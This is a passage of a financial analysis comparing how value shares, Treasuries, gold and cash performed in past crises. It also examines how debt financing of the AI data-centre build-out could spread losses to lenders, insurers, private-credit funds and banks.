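Value shares can hold up early in a crisis and then lose more than the market, as they did in the Depression. In 1929 large value shares gained 3 per cent while the market lost 15 per cent, so they must have looked safe. Over the next three years they lost 77 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the market. *Growth or Glamour?* reports that value shares at that time were sensitive to both kinds of bad news, and that they have been less sensitive to required returns only since 1963.

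In 2020 the pandemic cut the sales of many ordinary businesses, while technology companies gained customers. Russell's large value index returned 2.8 per cent for the year, and the whole market returned 23.5 per cent. The yearly figures combine the crash of February and March with a rapid recovery, so they do not measure how far value shares fell at their lowest. They do show that buying shares cheaply gives little protection when a shock hits the companies' customers.

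Holding foreign shares would not have protected investors in either period. According to RetireWire, the MSCI EAFE index, which covers developed markets outside the United States and Canada, lost 43 per cent in dollars over 2000–2002 and another 43 per cent in 2008. The index mixes value and growth shares, so it does not show how foreign value shares performed. But its losses show that avoiding American technology companies was not enough to get the gains that small American value shares made after 2000.

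The evidence includes very few independent cases. Muir's two American financial crises began in 1929 and 2007, and the slump of 1937 came in the aftermath of the first. The five busts in the table are too few to estimate the odds for the next one, but they show that value shares can lose heavily in a systemic crisis and that a technology bust need not cause such losses.

### How long the recovery took

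The next table shows the first year in which each group's value, with dividends reinvested, ended above its earlier year-end peak, and how many years had passed since that peak.

| | After the bust of 2000–2002 | After the bust of 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Large value | 2003 (3 years) | 2012 (6 years) |
| Large growth | 2013 (14 years) | 2011 (4 years) |
| Small value | 2003 (2 years) | 2012 (6 years) |
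| Whole market | 2006 (7 years) | 2012 (5 years) |

Large growth shares were still 21 per cent below their 1999 level at the end of 2007, when the second crash began. They did not pass that level until 2013. Consumer prices had risen by more than a third by then, so investors who had bought at the 1999 level had still lost purchasing power.

After 2008 the order reversed, and large value shares took two years longer to recover than growth shares. Recovery times again depended on the index. Dimensional's large value index took seven years to regain its 2006 level, while its small value index took four and Russell's took six. After the crash of 1929, the whole market and Dimensional's two value indices each took about fifteen years to recover.

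Giannotto dates a long run of growth shares outperforming value shares from July 2006, before the financial crisis, to November 2021. Over those fifteen years, $1 in the growth index grew to about 2.4 times as much as $1 in the value index. Investors who buy value shares as protection many years before a crash can therefore miss out on large gains. From December 1978 to December 2022, however, the total returns of the two indices differed by less than 9 per cent.

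Value shares look better over a longer period. Dimensional's *When It's Value vs. Growth, History Is on Value's Side* (2023) reports that they beat growth shares by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year since 1927, before costs. Dimensional sells value funds, and its average includes decades when value shares were riskier than the market.

The recovery times are for investors who made no withdrawals. A retiree who had $100 in Russell's large value index at the end of 2006 and withdrew $4 at the end of every year would have had only $73 by the end of 2012, when an untouched investment had grown to $103. The retiree's balance would have passed $100 again in 2014, two years later than the index, because the withdrawals during the slump left less money to benefit from the recovery.

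## What happened to government bonds, gold, cash and other holdings in past crises

In 2008, broad funds of value and growth shares, both American and foreign, lost a third or more of their value, while owners of US government bonds made money. The table shows percentage returns, including interest and dividends, in four periods that contained a crash. Treasury bills, which the US government repays within a year, represent cash.

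| | 2000–2002 | 2008 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American shares (S&P 500) | −38 | −37 | +18 | −18 |
| Treasury bills | +12 | +2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Ten-year Treasuries | +42 | +20 | +11 | −17 |
| Long Treasuries | +48 | +26 | +18 | −29 |
| Long investment-grade corporate bonds | +45 | +9 | +14 | −26 |
| High-yield bonds | −2 | −26 | +7 | −11 |
| Gold | +20 | +4 | +25 | 0 |
| Commodities | +38 | −35 | −3 | +16 |
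| Listed property | +53 | −38 | −5 | −25 |
| Foreign shares, developed markets | −43 | −43 | +8 | −14 |
| Foreign shares, emerging markets | −37 | −53 | +19 | −20 |

Most of the figures for the first two periods are based on the yearly returns in Huxley and Burns' *The Illusion of Extrapolating Randomness from Periodic Tables* (2020). Those for ten-year Treasuries are based on NYU Stern's *Annual Returns on Stock, T.Bonds and T.Bills*. The gold figures use the London price, and the rest come from widely used indices.

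In every crisis in the table, at least one type of holding did not lose value. After the internet crash, the heavy losses were limited to shares. Listed property (shares in companies that own and let buildings) gained 53 per cent over the three years, but it lost 38 per cent in 2008 because property loans were at the centre of that crisis.

Returns on corporate bonds in 2008 depended on the borrower. High-yield bonds, issued by companies with weak credit, lost about a quarter. Long-dated bonds of strong companies gained 9 per cent, but a broader index of investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) lost about 5 per cent. Markets recovered much of their losses quickly. Callan reports that high-yield bonds returned 58 per cent in 2009 and emerging-market shares returned 79 per cent.

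Most assets fell together in 2022, a year without a financial crisis. Inflation had surged, and central banks were raising interest rates. Cambridge Associates (2023) put the loss at 18.1 per cent for American shares and 17.0 per cent for bonds, which had their worst drawdown on record. A portfolio of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent ten-year Treasuries lost almost 18 per cent in 2022, compared with about 14 per cent in 2008, even though shares fell only half as much in 2022.

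Bonds look better over a longer period. In NYU Stern's data, American shares lost money in 25 calendar years between 1928 and 2018, and ten-year Treasuries gained in 21 of those years. Treasuries lost money in the other four (1931, 1941, 1969 and 2018), and the largest loss was 5 per cent.

Inflation wiped out some of those gains. In 1973 and 1974 ten-year Treasuries returned nearly 6 per cent in total, but consumer prices rose by about 22 per cent, so their owners lost about 13 per cent of their purchasing power. Owners of Treasury bills lost about 6 per cent of theirs.

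Other forms of cash were not always as safe as Treasury bills. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers treated like a bank account, held Lehman Brothers debt. In September 2008 it could no longer repay each dollar invested in full. Savers then pulled money out of similar funds until the US Treasury guaranteed them.

### What the yearly figures hide

Yearly returns are a useful measure for an investor who can hold until the end of the year, but gold and even Treasuries were less dependable for someone who had to sell during the panic.

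| % return | October 2008 | All of 2008 | 9–18 March 2020 | All of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American shares | −17 | −37 | −13 | +18 |
| Gold | −17 | +4 | −11 | +25 |
| Ten-year Treasuries | −1 | +20 | −6 | +11 |

Gold lost as much as shares in October 2008 but still ended the year with a gain. It fell about 30 per cent from its peak that March to its low in late October. Gold is easy to sell at almost any hour, so investors who faced margin calls on other holdings sold it to raise cash. The dollar also rose sharply that autumn, which tends to lower the dollar price of gold.

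Gold has a decent record over whole bear markets. Quantpedia's *Understanding Gold* cites a comparison of 11 major falls in American shares, in which gold rose eight times and fell less than shares the other three times. But gold's price is about as volatile as the S&P 500, so it is a poor place to keep money the owner may need on a particular day.

Put options, which pay out when share prices fall below a set level, offer more dependable protection. *The Best of Strategies for the Worst of Times*, by Harvey, Hoyle and colleagues, compared several defences against a share crash and found that holding put options at all times was the most reliable. It was also the most expensive, because the investor has to keep buying new options as the old ones expire.

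### The dash for cash of March 2020

As the pandemic spread, American shares fell 34 per cent between 19 February and 23 March 2020. Treasuries rose at first, as they usually do in a panic. Then, from 9 to 18 March, the yield on ten-year Treasuries jumped by 0.64 percentage points while shares kept falling, as Vissing-Jorgensen (2021) describes in *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020*. The rise in yield lowered the bonds' price by about 6 per cent. According to BIS's *Bond markets and central banks*, a summary of her research, neither higher expected inflation nor fear of a government default explains the jump.

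The sellers needed cash. Vissing-Jorgensen traces the jump to sales by mutual funds, foreign official institutions such as central banks, and hedge funds. Savers withdrew money from bond funds, whose managers sold Treasuries because they could sell little else at a reasonable price. Foreign central banks wanted dollars to support their currencies. Hedge funds closed the Treasury basis trade, some because rising margins had set off the margin spiral.

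Someone who sells a Treasury usually sells it to a dealer, often part of a large bank, which keeps the bond until it finds another buyer. Dealers can hold only a limited number of bonds because they must fund each one and hold capital against it. When so many sellers arrived at once, the dealers could not keep up. Duffie (2020) reports in *Still the World's Safe Haven?* that the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices widened tenfold, and the quantity that investors could trade near the best price fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

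Investors normally accept a lower yield on Treasuries because the bonds are easy to sell or borrow against. *Are US Treasury Bonds Still a Safe Haven?* (He and Krishnamurthy, 2020) calls this benefit a convenience yield. *Treasury Inconvenience Yields during the COVID-19 Crisis* (He, Nagel and Song, 2022) argues that it turned negative in March 2020. Dealers had to take on so many bonds that they wanted extra compensation for holding them. Rules that limit a bank's total leverage added to the cost of holding the bonds, because they require capital even against a bond that is certain to be repaid.

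On 15 March the Federal Reserve announced it would buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries, but three days later the ten-year yield was higher than before the announcement. The yield fell only after the Fed stepped up its purchases on 19 March. Vissing-Jorgensen concludes that the purchases had more effect on yields than the announcement. She checked for other events that might explain the reversal, and found that yields on mortgage bonds also reversed in line with the Fed's purchases of them. By the end of March the Fed had bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries, which the BIS says was more than it bought in any one of its three purchase programmes after 2008.

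The fall mainly hurt owners of long bonds. A bond's percentage loss is roughly the rise in its yield multiplied by its remaining years, or somewhat less for long maturities, so the same 0.64-point rise would cost the owner of a two-year Treasury little more than 1 per cent. An unleveraged investor who held ten-year bonds through the episode still made 11 per cent that year.

### The sell-off of April 2025

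Treasuries fell along with shares again after President Trump announced high tariffs on 2 April 2025. The S&P 500 lost 12 per cent in four trading days. The ten-year Treasury yield first dropped to about 4 per cent, as investors worried about growth, and then climbed to about 4.5 per cent by 11 April. That rise cut the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 4 per cent.

Some of the selling resembled 2020, since leveraged funds were closing bets on the gap between Treasury yields and swap rates. But the dollar fell in April 2025, whereas it had risen sharply in March 2020. In a dash for cash, foreigners sell American assets to get dollars. A falling dollar suggests that some were instead moving their money out of the United States. That is a more worrying reason for Treasuries to fall, because emergency lending does little to change it.

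Trading became more expensive, but the market kept working, and the Fed made no emergency purchases. Shares rebounded when the government suspended most of the new tariffs on 9 April, and the ten-year yield was back below 4.2 per cent by the end of the month.

### Why bonds sometimes fall with shares

A government bond pays fixed sums, so its price depends mostly on interest rates and expected inflation. If investors fear a recession, they expect the central bank to cut rates, and bonds that pay the old, higher rate become more valuable. If they fear inflation, they demand a higher yield, and bond prices fall. Shares tend to fall in either case, so bonds offset those losses only when investors fear a recession.

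*Macroeconomic Drivers of Bond and Equity Risks* (Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira, 2020) uses this idea to explain a large change in how bonds and shares move together. It estimates that the correlation between inflation and the output gap (how far the economy is running above or below its normal capacity) switched from negative to positive in 2001. Before then, inflation was often high when the economy was weak, which hurt both bonds and shares. Afterwards, inflation tended to fall in recessions, so bonds rose when shares fell.

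The central bank's response matters as well. The same three economists' survey, *Bond-Stock Comovements* (2026), describes models that imply the following results.

| What goes wrong | Central bank's response | Shares | Long government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers spend less | Cuts interest rates | Fall | Rise |
| Oil or other costs jump | Raises rates sharply | Fall | Fall |
| Oil or other costs jump | Keeps rates steady | Hold up or rise | Fall |

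In the third case, inflation rises while the interest rate does not change, so borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms. This supports the economy and share prices, but the inflation erodes the value of a bond's fixed payments. The worst combination for investors who rely on bonds for protection is therefore frequent cost shocks and a central bank determined to suppress inflation, as in the 1980s.

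The survey also calculates the beta of ten-year government bonds against local shares in the United States, Britain and the euro area, using daily data up to June 2025. This beta was positive in the late twentieth century, turned negative around 2000, and rose above zero again between 2023 and 2025. Changes in inflation-adjusted interest rates explain more of the recent increase than changes in expected inflation do. Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira think it is too early to tell whether the old pattern has returned.

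On their measure, American bonds still had a negative beta in 2022, when they lost 17 per cent. This is partly because the measure averages figures over three years, so the 2022 value still reflects 2020. Beta can also miss a steady decline, as with the invented asset B. Bonds can do relatively well on days when shares fall and still lose money over the year.

A high starting yield protects a bond investor even when the beta is unfavourable, which helps to explain the 21 good years out of 25. In the 1970s and 1980s, a bond could yield 7 per cent or more, lose 3 per cent of its price as shares fell, and still show a gain for the year.

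Bond prices do not always rise when investors become more nervous. Nervous investors pay less for anything they consider risky, which may include bonds if bonds have been falling with shares. The survey found that before 2000, bonds moved more closely with shares when investors demanded high compensation for risk. After 2000, bonds moved more strongly in the opposite direction to shares at such times. Panic in an inflationary period might therefore deepen a fall in bond prices, although this inference rests on a statistical association over a few decades rather than on many separate crises.

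Doubts about public debt can have the same effect as doubts about inflation. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and both British government bonds and the pound fell steeply. The survey finds that the inflation part of the bond beta rose in Britain afterwards but not in the United States or the euro area, which suggests a loss of confidence in the British government's policy in particular.

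### How central banks stop forced selling

A fund that faces a margin call sells because it needs cash by a deadline. A central bank can create money and lend it to the banks and dealers that finance such funds, so those lenders are less likely to call in their loans. It can also buy the assets that others are trying to sell. In the earlier example, if the leveraged fund's lenders had agreed to wait, it would have sold nothing and value shares would not have fallen.

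In 2008 the Fed relied first on lending. After Lehman failed on 15 September, loans to banks, dealers and foreign central banks helped push the Fed's total assets from about $0.9 trillion to more than $2.2 trillion by mid-December. Dollar loans to foreign central banks peaked at over $580 billion. In late October the Fed began buying commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies use to pay wages and suppliers, and by January 2009 it held about $350 billion of it.

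Large purchases of longer-term debt came later. On 25 November 2008 the Fed announced that it would buy $600 billion of mortgage bonds and debt from the government-backed housing agencies. In March 2009 it expanded the programme to $1.75 trillion, including $300 billion of Treasuries.

In March 2020 the Fed took a similar series of steps in three weeks. It had cut interest rates almost to zero by 15 March, restarted its loans to dealers and its purchases of commercial paper on 17 March, and removed the limit on its bond purchases on 23 March. It also promised for the first time to buy corporate bonds. Its total assets grew from about $4.2 trillion in late February to more than $7 trillion in June.

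*Bond markets in Spring 2020 and the response of the Federal Reserve* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) points out that a central bank can stop a run without buying anything, but must buy a great deal when sellers need cash. In a run, people sell because they expect others to sell, so a credible promise of support removes their reason for selling. This roughly describes the corporate bond market, where prices recovered soon after the Fed's announcement of 23 March, and the Fed eventually bought only about $14 billion of corporate bonds and funds that held them. Many sellers of Treasuries, by contrast, needed cash regardless of what other investors did.

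Neither kind of help guarantees that share prices will stop falling, because a central bank can keep a sound company supplied with credit but can't replace its lost customers. In 2020 American shares reached their low on 23 March, the day of the broadest announcement, and then recovered quickly. In 2008 they kept falling for almost six months after the emergency lending expanded.

### Rescue when inflation is high

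In 2008 and 2020, central banks could use the same measures to rescue markets and support the economy because both crises pushed inflation down. When inflation is high, buying bonds to rescue markets conflicts with fighting inflation, because it lowers long-term interest rates and encourages people to borrow and spend. If investors conclude that the central bank has given up on controlling inflation, they may demand higher yields and sell still more bonds.

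The United States was in this position in late 2026. On 16 September the Fed raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent. The Straits Times' *US Fed hikes rates in search of ‘timelier’ drop in inflation* (2026) reports that Fed policymakers expected inflation of 3.7 per cent for the year and expected it to return to their 2 per cent target only in 2029. Sixteen of the 18 projected at least one more increase by the end of the year.

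Ten-year Treasury yields had reached a 19-year high of more than 5 per cent two days earlier. They were 5.29 per cent on 30 September and 4.94 per cent on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026). On 27 November, when investors expected another rate increase in December, Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026) gave the yield as 4.92 per cent.

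These high rates make Treasuries a better defence in one respect. The price of a new ten-year bond yielding 5 per cent rises by about 17 per cent if a recession lowers the yield to 3 per cent, and falls by about 14 per cent if the yield rises to 7 per cent. The interest also offsets small losses. A buyer at 5 per cent breaks even after a year if yields have risen by about 0.7 percentage points. At 1.5 per cent, roughly the yield before the 2022 bond crash, a rise of 0.2 points would be enough to cause a loss. The Fed also had room to cut its own rate by almost 4 points, compared with about 1.5 at the start of 2020.

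An AI bust might also ease the conflict. The Straits Times lists AI spending, tariffs and an energy shock from the war with Iran among the causes of inflation in 2026. A collapse in AI spending would reduce demand, and bonds usually rise when demand falls. But tariffs and the energy shock could keep inflation high, and the Fed might then cut rates later or by less than it did in 2008 and 2020.

Some economists reply that a central bank can rescue a market while still fighting inflation if it keeps emergency purchases separate from interest-rate policy. The Bank of England did this in the autumn of 2022, when British inflation was about 10 per cent. Many pension funds had borrowed to buy more long-dated government bonds. When bond prices collapsed after the government announced tax cuts, these funds had to supply more collateral, so they sold bonds and pushed prices down further.

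On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated bonds a day until 14 October, which gave the funds time to raise money. The yield on 30-year bonds dropped by about a full percentage point that day. The Bank bought only £19.3 billion in total and stopped on the date it had announced. It raised its interest rate by 0.75 percentage points on 3 November and had sold all the bonds by 12 January 2023. Investors could see that the purchases were temporary and had a narrow purpose, so they could more easily believe that the Bank was still serious about inflation.

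The Fed similarly set up an emergency loan programme for banks on 12 March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and raised interest rates ten days later. Loans are easier than asset purchases to keep separate from interest-rate policy because they end when the borrower repays.

The main difficulty with applying these examples to a larger crisis is size. The Bank of England bought about 1 per cent of the British government bond market, from a fairly small group of sellers with a known problem. In March 2020 the Fed bought about 6 per cent of a far larger market within weeks. It kept those bonds after trading recovered and went on buying until March 2022. The British government also helped by dropping most of the tax cuts that had caused the trouble, and a central bank can't count on such help.

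## How the AI build-out is financed and who would bear the losses

Until 2026, the largest AI companies paid for most of their data centres from their own cash flow, so shareholders would have taken most of the losses if AI had disappointed. Now that these companies and their partners borrow much more, lenders would share the losses. The risk of a systemic crisis depends largely on who those lenders are.

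### How much debt there is

The Federal Reserve's report of 13 November 2026 included its first detailed study of this borrowing. The table gives the main figures, as reported by Lichtenberg and EconoTimes.

| What the Fed measured | Amount |
|---|---|
| New debt for advanced computing, 2026 up to October | over $680 billion |
| Publicly traded debt of this kind outstanding in October | over $1.1 trillion |
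| Debt on the balance sheets of seven large companies | about $800 billion |
| Leases that the seven have signed but that have not begun | over $1 trillion |
| The seven companies' purchase contracts and guarantees | over $2 trillion |
| Exposure of the largest American banks | close to $1 trillion |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. New borrowing for computing was $130 billion in 2023. Since then, it has risen from less than 6 per cent to about 31 per cent of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies.

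These figures overlap, so adding them would count some money more than once. Most of the bonds that companies sold in 2026 are still outstanding, so the $1.1 trillion includes them. It probably also includes many of the seven companies' own bonds. Banks' exposure includes loans to funds that lend to data-centre developers. A developer may also use a lease as security for a loan, in which case the lease and the loan are both claims on the same rent.

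In November 2026, the Bank of England estimated much the same obligations at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The Bank also expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of investment-grade issuance worldwide. That share is much lower than the Fed's 31 per cent because it covers fewer borrowers and compares them with a larger market.

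In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half the money to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. That outside funding would total at least $2.5 trillion.

The Bank of England reported in July 2026 that analysts' forecast for hyperscalers' investment in 2028 had risen from less than $600 billion to more than $1 trillion since December. Meanwhile, the companies' free cash flow, the money left after investment, was falling. Some of the extra money will come from selling shares, which is safer for the financial system than borrowing. Alphabet raised almost $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026.

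### What the $3 trillion of promises contains

Leases, purchase contracts and guarantees make up more than $3 trillion of the Fed's figures. Most of this is not hidden debt. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings.

| Type of promise | Amount | Largest item |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not begun | $1,140 billion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
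| Purchase and supply contracts | $1,930 billion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Nearly all of this is the companies' own future bills, and some of it is not for AI. Alphabet's $707 billion, for instance, includes contracts for content. Many of the purchase contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes the money even if it no longer wants the goods.

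The Fed adds up the payments at face value, although many are due years from now. If a company owes $100 of rent in equal parts over 15 years, those payments are worth about $65 today at an interest rate of 6 per cent. In return, the company gets the use of a building. If a fall in AI demand left the space worth only half the agreed rent, the company would lose about $32 in today's money.

Only the guarantees require a company to pay because another company has failed or an asset has lost value. They made up about 4 per cent of the total in mid-2026, but in August Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, which nearly doubled the value of the guarantees to $220 billion.

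### One financing, step by step

Suppose a young AI company wants to use $10 billion of chips but cannot afford to buy them. The amounts in this example are invented, but the arrangement resembles those the Fed describes.

1. A developer creates a special-purpose company, a separate business that exists only to own the chips, and puts $2 billion into it.
2. The AI company becomes the tenant. It signs a four-year lease for $2.1 billion a year and agrees to pay the running costs.
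3. The chipmaker guarantees that the chips will be worth at least $3 billion when the lease ends. If they then sell for $1 billion, it must pay the other $2 billion.
4. A private-credit fund, which lends investors' money directly to companies, lends the special-purpose company $8 billion at 8 per cent. The lease, the guarantee and the chips are its security.
5. The special-purpose company buys the chips. Each year it passes $1.75 billion of the rent to the lender and keeps $0.35 billion for the developer. After four years it still owes $3 billion, which it repays by selling the chips and, if necessary, using the guarantee.

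The AI company gets its computing power without borrowing, and the chipmaker makes a $10 billion sale. The lender relies on a tenant with little money of its own, so it wants a financially stronger company to back the deal.

Contracts divide the risk in different ways. Meta, for example, rents a campus in Louisiana and has also guaranteed the value of the buildings. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts that guarantee at $28 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable. If Meta no longer needed the campus, it could owe money under both the lease and the guarantee.

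In Ohio, SB Energy is the developer and OpenAI is the tenant. Nvidia's guarantee there covers OpenAI's insolvency or failure to pay, not the resale value of the chips. It takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years.

Lenders also face the risk that AI equipment and buildings become outdated before the loans are repaid. Shaping Tomorrow puts the useful life of AI hardware at four to six years, while the Bank of England found that debt for AI investment usually runs for more than ten. Most of that debt has paid for buildings, which last longer than chips, but a building can also become outdated if it cannot supply the power or cooling that new chips need. If a tenant leaves after five years, when half of a ten-year loan is still unpaid, the lender depends on someone else wanting the space.

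### Circular financing

Suppose the chipmaker also bought $2 billion of the AI company's shares shortly before the lease was signed. The AI company can use this money to pay nearly all of the first year's rent. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, which investors may take as a sign of strong demand, although the AI company's customers have not yet paid for anything.

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, has several such relationships. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and also supply its computing power, and that Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to invest.

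Such deals can make business sense because a supplier may know better than a bank which customers will succeed. But the AI company in the example owes $8.4 billion of rent over four years, so the chipmaker's $2 billion can only keep it going while it looks for paying customers.

If it does not find them, it may fail after paying one year's rent. The special-purpose company still owes $6.9 billion. Other AI companies are in trouble too, so used chips are hard to sell, and the whole set brings in only $4 billion. The table compares the losses under the two kinds of guarantee.

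| $ billion | Put in or still owed | Loss if the chipmaker guaranteed resale value | Loss if the chipmaker guaranteed the tenant's payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker, shares in the tenant | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Chipmaker, payment under the guarantee | – | 0 | 2.9 |
| Developer, capital in the special-purpose company | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Private-credit fund, loan | 6.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6.9** | **6.9** |

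The resale guarantee does not help the lender because the chips sold for more than the guaranteed $3 billion. A guarantee of the tenant's payments, assumed here to cover the lender's whole shortfall, moves the $2.9 billion loss to the chipmaker. (The developer has recovered a little of its $2 billion from the first year's rent, which the table ignores.)

The loss can spread further if the private-credit fund has borrowed. Suppose the fund had $20 billion of assets and had financed $8 billion of them with a bank loan.

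| The fund's balance sheet, $ billion | Before the default | After the default |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and cash | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| Debt to the bank | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Investors' capital | 12.0 | 9.1 |

The fund's investors lose almost a quarter of their money. The bank loses nothing, but its loan has grown from 40 to 47 per cent of the fund's assets. If the bank wants the ratio back at 40 per cent, the fund must repay $1.9 billion. The fund could raise that money by refusing to renew a loan to a healthy manufacturer, so an AI default would hurt a company with no AI business.

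A guarantee from the chipmaker would protect the fund and the manufacturer from losses. This protection is weakest in a general AI bust, because the chipmaker would have to pay on many guarantees while its own sales were collapsing. Each default would also put more used chips on the market, reducing the value of the chips securing other loans.

### Who holds the debt

Holders of the riskier debt include high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private-credit vehicles such as business development companies, which are American investment funds that lend mostly to small and medium-sized companies. Banks lend directly to AI companies and also to some of these holders.

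| Holder | How leveraged? | Can its investors withdraw quickly? | AI exposure relative to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-yield bond funds | Usually little | Yes, often daily | Small at the end of 2025, rising in 2026 |
| Life insurers | Highly | Usually only at a cost | Unknown |
| Business development companies and other private-credit funds | Moderately, but with wide differences | Often not, or only in limited amounts | Unknown for the group |
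| Banks | Highly | Yes, depositors can | Close to $1 trillion in all; the division between safe and risky borrowers is unknown |

How much a holder would suffer depends on three numbers:

loss as a share of capital = leverage × share of assets in AI debt × proportion of that debt lost.

Suppose AI debt makes up 10 per cent of a holder's assets and loses 30 per cent of its value. A bond fund that has not borrowed loses 3 per cent of its capital, a private-credit fund with assets of 2 times its capital loses 6 per cent, and a life insurer with assets of 10 times its capital loses 30 per cent. Even a small exposure could therefore matter for insurers, and the size of their exposure is among the least known.

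Life insurers are better protected against sudden withdrawals. Many of their policies run for decades, so they can keep a bond whose price has fallen and wait for repayment. Waiting helps only if the borrower eventually pays. An insurer with permanent losses might have to rebuild its capital and buy fewer corporate bonds, which would make borrowing harder for other companies.

AI debt is becoming a larger part of what ordinary bond funds own. According to the Bank of England's July report, AI issuers made up 1 per cent of a leading index of American high-yield bonds at the end of 2025. But in the first half of 2026, they accounted for 41 per cent of new high-yield bonds, excluding those that refinanced old debt. Savers can usually take their money out of these funds within days, so losses on AI bonds could lead to withdrawals that force managers to sell other companies' bonds too.

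**Private credit.** The same report cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025. Investors were already nervous by 2026. 樊 reports that the prices of business development companies had fallen, that investors were withdrawing more than they put in, and that funds were still limiting withdrawals. Such limits prevent a fire sale of loans that are hard to sell, but investors who cannot get the cash they need from a private-credit fund may sell shares instead, including value shares.

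Banks have lent to private-credit funds, though nobody knows exactly how much. Shaping Tomorrow cites the FSB's finding that banks had granted these funds about $220 billion in credit lines, including undrawn amounts. Commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion. The FSB put the whole private-credit market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024.

The investors' capital absorbs the first losses, so the fund in the example would have to lose 60 per cent of its assets before its bank lost anything. Banks are therefore more likely to suffer from funds drawing on their credit lines all at once, as companies did in 2008, than from large losses on the loans.

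**Banks.** The Fed's figure of almost $1 trillion covers large technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose companies, private-credit vehicles and utilities. A loan to Microsoft and a loan to a new developer both count towards it, although the risks are very different. A 10 per cent loss on the whole amount would cost banks almost $100 billion.

For comparison, the Fed's 2025 stress test estimated that 22 large banks could lose nearly $550 billion in a severe recession and still meet their capital requirements. An AI bust that also caused a recession would bring both AI-related losses and broader recession losses, which would partly overlap. The total does not show how evenly the exposure is spread across banks, and a loss that the banking system could absorb might still ruin one bank that had lent too much to a few developers.

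The largest gap in the data concerns how the lenders are linked. The Fed cannot measure all AI debt because many private loans do not trade publicly. The commentator Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, considers the complexity of this financing the Fed's new challenge. One insurer might hold a developer's bonds, shares in a private-credit fund that lent to the same developer, and bonds of the hyperscaler that rents the building. These look like three separate investments, but they all depend on demand for the same data centre.

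### Why the losses might stay contained

The companies at the centre of the build-out are much stronger than the typical borrower before a debt crisis. Most hyperscalers have low debt ratios and credit ratings of AA- or better, according to the Bank of England's July report. They also have large businesses outside AI. If they cancelled new data centres, their cash flow could recover quickly, though they would still owe money under contracts they had already signed.

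Households are in better shape than they were before 2008. 樊 reports that household debt was below its historical median relative to GDP and that most homeowners had substantial home equity. Banks' capital was close to a record high. An AI bust would still hurt people who lost their jobs or savings, but it would not begin with millions of borrowers unable to repay their mortgages.

Business debt was also falling slowly relative to GDP, because the debt of companies outside AI had grown more slowly than the economy and offset the rapid growth of AI debt. This kept the United States outside Greenwood and colleagues' "red zone" in late 2026, although the ratio remained in the top quarter of its historical range. The ratio leaves out leases that have not begun, so it does not capture everything companies have promised to pay.

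Losses might also stay contained because the AI boom consists of several segments with different owners and lenders. If the shares of AI developers crash, their shareholders lose money, but Microsoft's bondholders might not. If a small company that rents out chips defaults, the loss may stop at one private-credit fund. A bust could therefore destroy a great deal of wealth without overwhelming any group of lenders.

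Guarantees and circular financing connect these segments. The Fed expects that large technology companies may absorb losses from weaker ones, so a chip-rental company's failure could also hurt Nvidia. This may help someone who owns only value shares, because a rich company's shareholders would take losses that might otherwise reach a leveraged lender. The danger is greater if the guarantor runs short of money, or if so many projects fail that the guarantees cover only part of the losses.

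### How they could spread to other borrowers

A steelmaker and a data-centre developer may share a lender even if they have nothing else in common. If AI loans damage that lender, the steelmaker has to find another, which is hardest when several lenders have made similar bad loans. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) quotes the Bank of England's warning in November that the growth of AI financing was deepening interconnections and making it "more likely for stress in one area to propagate to another".

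Poor information could make this worse, because investors who cannot tell which funds hold the bad loans have a reason to leave all of them. A private-credit fund that lends only to dentists and food producers might then face withdrawals because a competitor lent to data centres. Highly leveraged hedge funds could add to the pressure by selling other assets.

Yet an AI bust would also remove some very large borrowers from the market. The Bank of England thinks demand for AI financing may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. If AI companies stopped borrowing while lenders stayed healthy, sound companies might be able to raise money more cheaply. This benefit might be modest, because in July the Bank had seen little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. Whether other companies gain or lose from the end of the boom depends on how badly it damages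 their lenders.

### What central banks and credit markets expected

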